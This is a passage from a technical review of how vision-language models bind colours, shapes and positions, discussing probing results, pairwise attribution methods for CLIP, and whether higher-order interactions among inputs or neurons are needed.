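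To check that the link is a position rather than a code for the object, they used pictures of four shapes in a 2 × 2 grid and asked for the colour of one. They computed the average difference between the attention keys at two places,

$$\mathbf{D}_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}\,[\mathbf{k}_B - \mathbf{k}_A] ,$$

over many pictures, so that it didn't depend on which objects were there. Then they added it to the keys of the object at $A$ and subtracted it from those of the object at $B$. In layers 21 to 28, this made the model give the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. Adding one vector was enough to change which colour went with which shape.

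The position signal was weaker when objects shared features. In a 4 × 4 grid, the model described the missing object correctly 79 per cent of the time when colours and shapes varied widely, and 59 per cent when many objects shared them. Assouel and colleagues replaced the last position's vector at layer 18 with an average vector for the same target location from the more varied pictures, which raised accuracy to 70 per cent. Weak position signals therefore explain about half of the loss, at least in this model.

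Handling objects one at a time can also reduce errors. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before counting. After training on pictures with at most ten objects, it did well on pictures with 11 to 15. A version trained to give the number directly scored zero on those larger counts. The written list also gives the model more steps and more detailed training examples, so the gain may not come from better binding alone.

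### How much of binding is pairwise

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what order of interaction a probe needs to recover bindings. The pictures contained 18 of the 64 possible combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. Probes used the output of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, to predict which combinations were present. Identifying them exactly takes 39.9 bits. The last column excludes what can be inferred from knowing only which colours and shapes appear in the picture.

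| Input to the probe | Type of probe | Information recovered | Beyond separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary vector | quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary vector | deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors | attention, then quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A linear probe recovers almost no information about binding, as expected from the sum of feature vectors above. A quadratic probe, which can also use products of two entries, recovers nearly as much as a deep network, which can use products of any order. Much of this information has a simple form. One probe multiplies a projection for colour by a projection for shape, and reuses each projection for every object with that colour or shape. It needed only 2.4 bits more than the full quadratic probe to describe the picture.

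This is the most direct evidence that pairs are enough for most of the binding in a vector, but it has limits. The deep network may have missed information that a better one would find. The attention probe combines more than two values, because its weights also depend on the patches. Huang and colleagues measured what a probe can recover from an image encoder, not what a VLM uses to answer a question.

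*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that even linear probes can recover bindings from CLIP's image vectors and from its text vectors. This disagrees with Huang and colleagues' linear result, possibly because the encoders or pictures differ. CLIP still confuses "red square, blue circle" with "blue square, red circle" when it matches pictures to captions, which the study attributes to poor alignment between the two kinds of vector. Applying one trained matrix $\mathbf{W}$ to the text vectors improved the matching. Apart from rescaling, the score is then $\mathbf{x}^\top \mathbf{W}\mathbf{y}$, which still has order two in the entries of the vectors, so the improvement came from combining different pairs of entries rather than larger groups.

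### Splitting CLIP's score into pairs

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, split CLIP's score into contributions from pairs of one image part and one text part. They start from the second difference between the real inputs $a$ and $b$ and two uninformative ones, a black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$:

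$$f(a, b) - f(r_a, b) - f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} .$$

To get $A_{ij}$, they change each input gradually from the uninformative version to the real one and average the derivatives along the way. The equation is exact except for the error from using a finite number of steps. If the three terms with uninformative inputs are close to zero, the pairs add up to the whole score.

Interactions between a word and an object are often meaningful. In photos of two different objects that the caption also names, the interaction between a word and the object it names raised CLIP's score in 97.1 per cent of cases. The mismatched interaction, between a word and the other object, lowered the score in 65.6 per cent.

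The pair values can add up exactly to the score even when the score has higher-order interactions. Suppose the score is $x_1 x_2 y$, the product of two patches and a word, with zero as the uninformative value. This is a third-order function, but the method gives $x_1 x_2 y / 2$ to each of the two patch-word pairs, and these add up to the whole score. The method always divides a joint effect among pairs, whatever the effect's order. Moeller and colleagues also apply it to vectors in the encoders' second-to-last layer, which already contain context from other patches and words.

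A better test is whether single tokens and pairs can predict what happens when parts of the input are missing. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, hid random sets of patches and words from CLIP, recorded the score each time, and fitted

$$\hat f(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij} ,$$

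where $M$ is the set of tokens left visible. The pair terms $e_{ij}$ are weighted Banzhaf interactions, a measure from the theory of cooperative games. Shapley interactions come from the same kind of fit but weight the sets differently. Anything that this formula can't predict must come from groups of three or more tokens, or from errors in the fit.

Pairwise interactions are clearly necessary. The researchers combined up to four photos into one image, listed the objects in the text, and measured what share of each explanation linked the right words to the right photos, with 0.25 expected by chance.

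| Method | One object | Two objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, single tokens | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Banzhaf values, single tokens | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Shapley interactions, with pairs | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Banzhaf interactions, with pairs | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

This result was predictable, because methods that score single tokens can't show which word goes with which object. It doesn't show that pairs are sufficient. Baniecki and colleagues plot how much of the variation in CLIP's score their formula explains, but they don't state a typical share. They say that the explanations become less faithful as the number of tokens grows. They also found one possible third-order interaction, among two image patches showing parts of the printed word "town" and the word "town" in the caption.

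Some studies apply pairwise measures to models that answer questions. In one example from *MultiSHAP* (2025), the word "plates" interacted most strongly with the plates in the picture. In another, interactions between background words and unrelated image patches made a model confident in a wrong answer. Interactions between picture and text therefore don't guarantee a coherent answer.

### Correlations among neurons

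Step 4 of the argument is about correlations among three or more neurons, which are different from interactions among inputs. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closest to measuring them. It calculates how strongly the activations of each pair of neurons in a VLM layer correlate across tokens. No published study appears to have measured correlations among more than two neurons in a VLM, so there is no direct evidence for step 4.

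High-order correlations probably exist, but they wouldn't be an alternative to pairwise explanations. Suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and a third neuron computes $c = ab$. No two of them are correlated, since the averages of $ab$, $ac$ and $bc$ are all zero. But $abc$ is always 1, which is a perfect three-way correlation. The third neuron produces this correlation by multiplying its inputs, so the correlation doesn't explain how the inputs are combined.

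Correlations between layers are even less informative. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vectors before and after a layer have much in common even if the layer does nothing with the picture.

High-order structure is also common in systems that don't process pictures or text. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) finds that in large systems, synergy typically outweighs the information that components share. Finding synergy among a VLM's neurons would therefore mean little without a comparison, for example between correct and incorrect answers or between trained and untrained models.

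### The best case for high-order interactions

The best argument for the high-order view is that most methods would miss such interactions. Logit lenses, probes and ordinary SAEs describe a vector as a sum of separate directions, and the interaction measures for CLIP cover only pairs. *PolySAE* (2026), for example, extends an SAE with products of two or three features, and reports that the product of a feature for "coffee" and one for "star" corresponds to text about Starbucks, which neither feature identifies alone. The three-way products add context that clarifies what a pair means. These examples come from text, but pictures could need similar combinations, and the formula for the red square contains a three-way product.

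The best reply is that known mechanisms produce such products of picture and text features from simple parts. In Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, the model finds a location and then uses it to retrieve a feature. Researchers can redirect the answer by changing a few attention heads or adding one vector to some attention keys. If the answer depended on a precise pattern across many neurons, such small changes should usually produce nonsense instead of another object's colour or letter. This reply is strong for questions about shapes, letters and colours, but weaker for open-ended descriptions, where no one has traced the whole computation.

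Adding triples to Baniecki and colleagues' formula would test whether combining picture and text requires high-order interactions among inputs. With 196 patches and 30 words, there are 25,425 pairs but about 1.9 million triples, so fitting them all would take a lot of computation. Methods that assume only a few interactions matter could make it feasible. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm of this kind that handles about 1,000 inputs. If triples greatly improved the predictions, and did so mainly when the model bound features correctly, that would support the high-order view.

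To test this in neurons, researchers would have to alter the activations so that the three-way correlations disappeared but each neuron's distribution and each pair's correlation stayed the same. Step 4 predicts that the model would then stop giving coherent answers about the picture.
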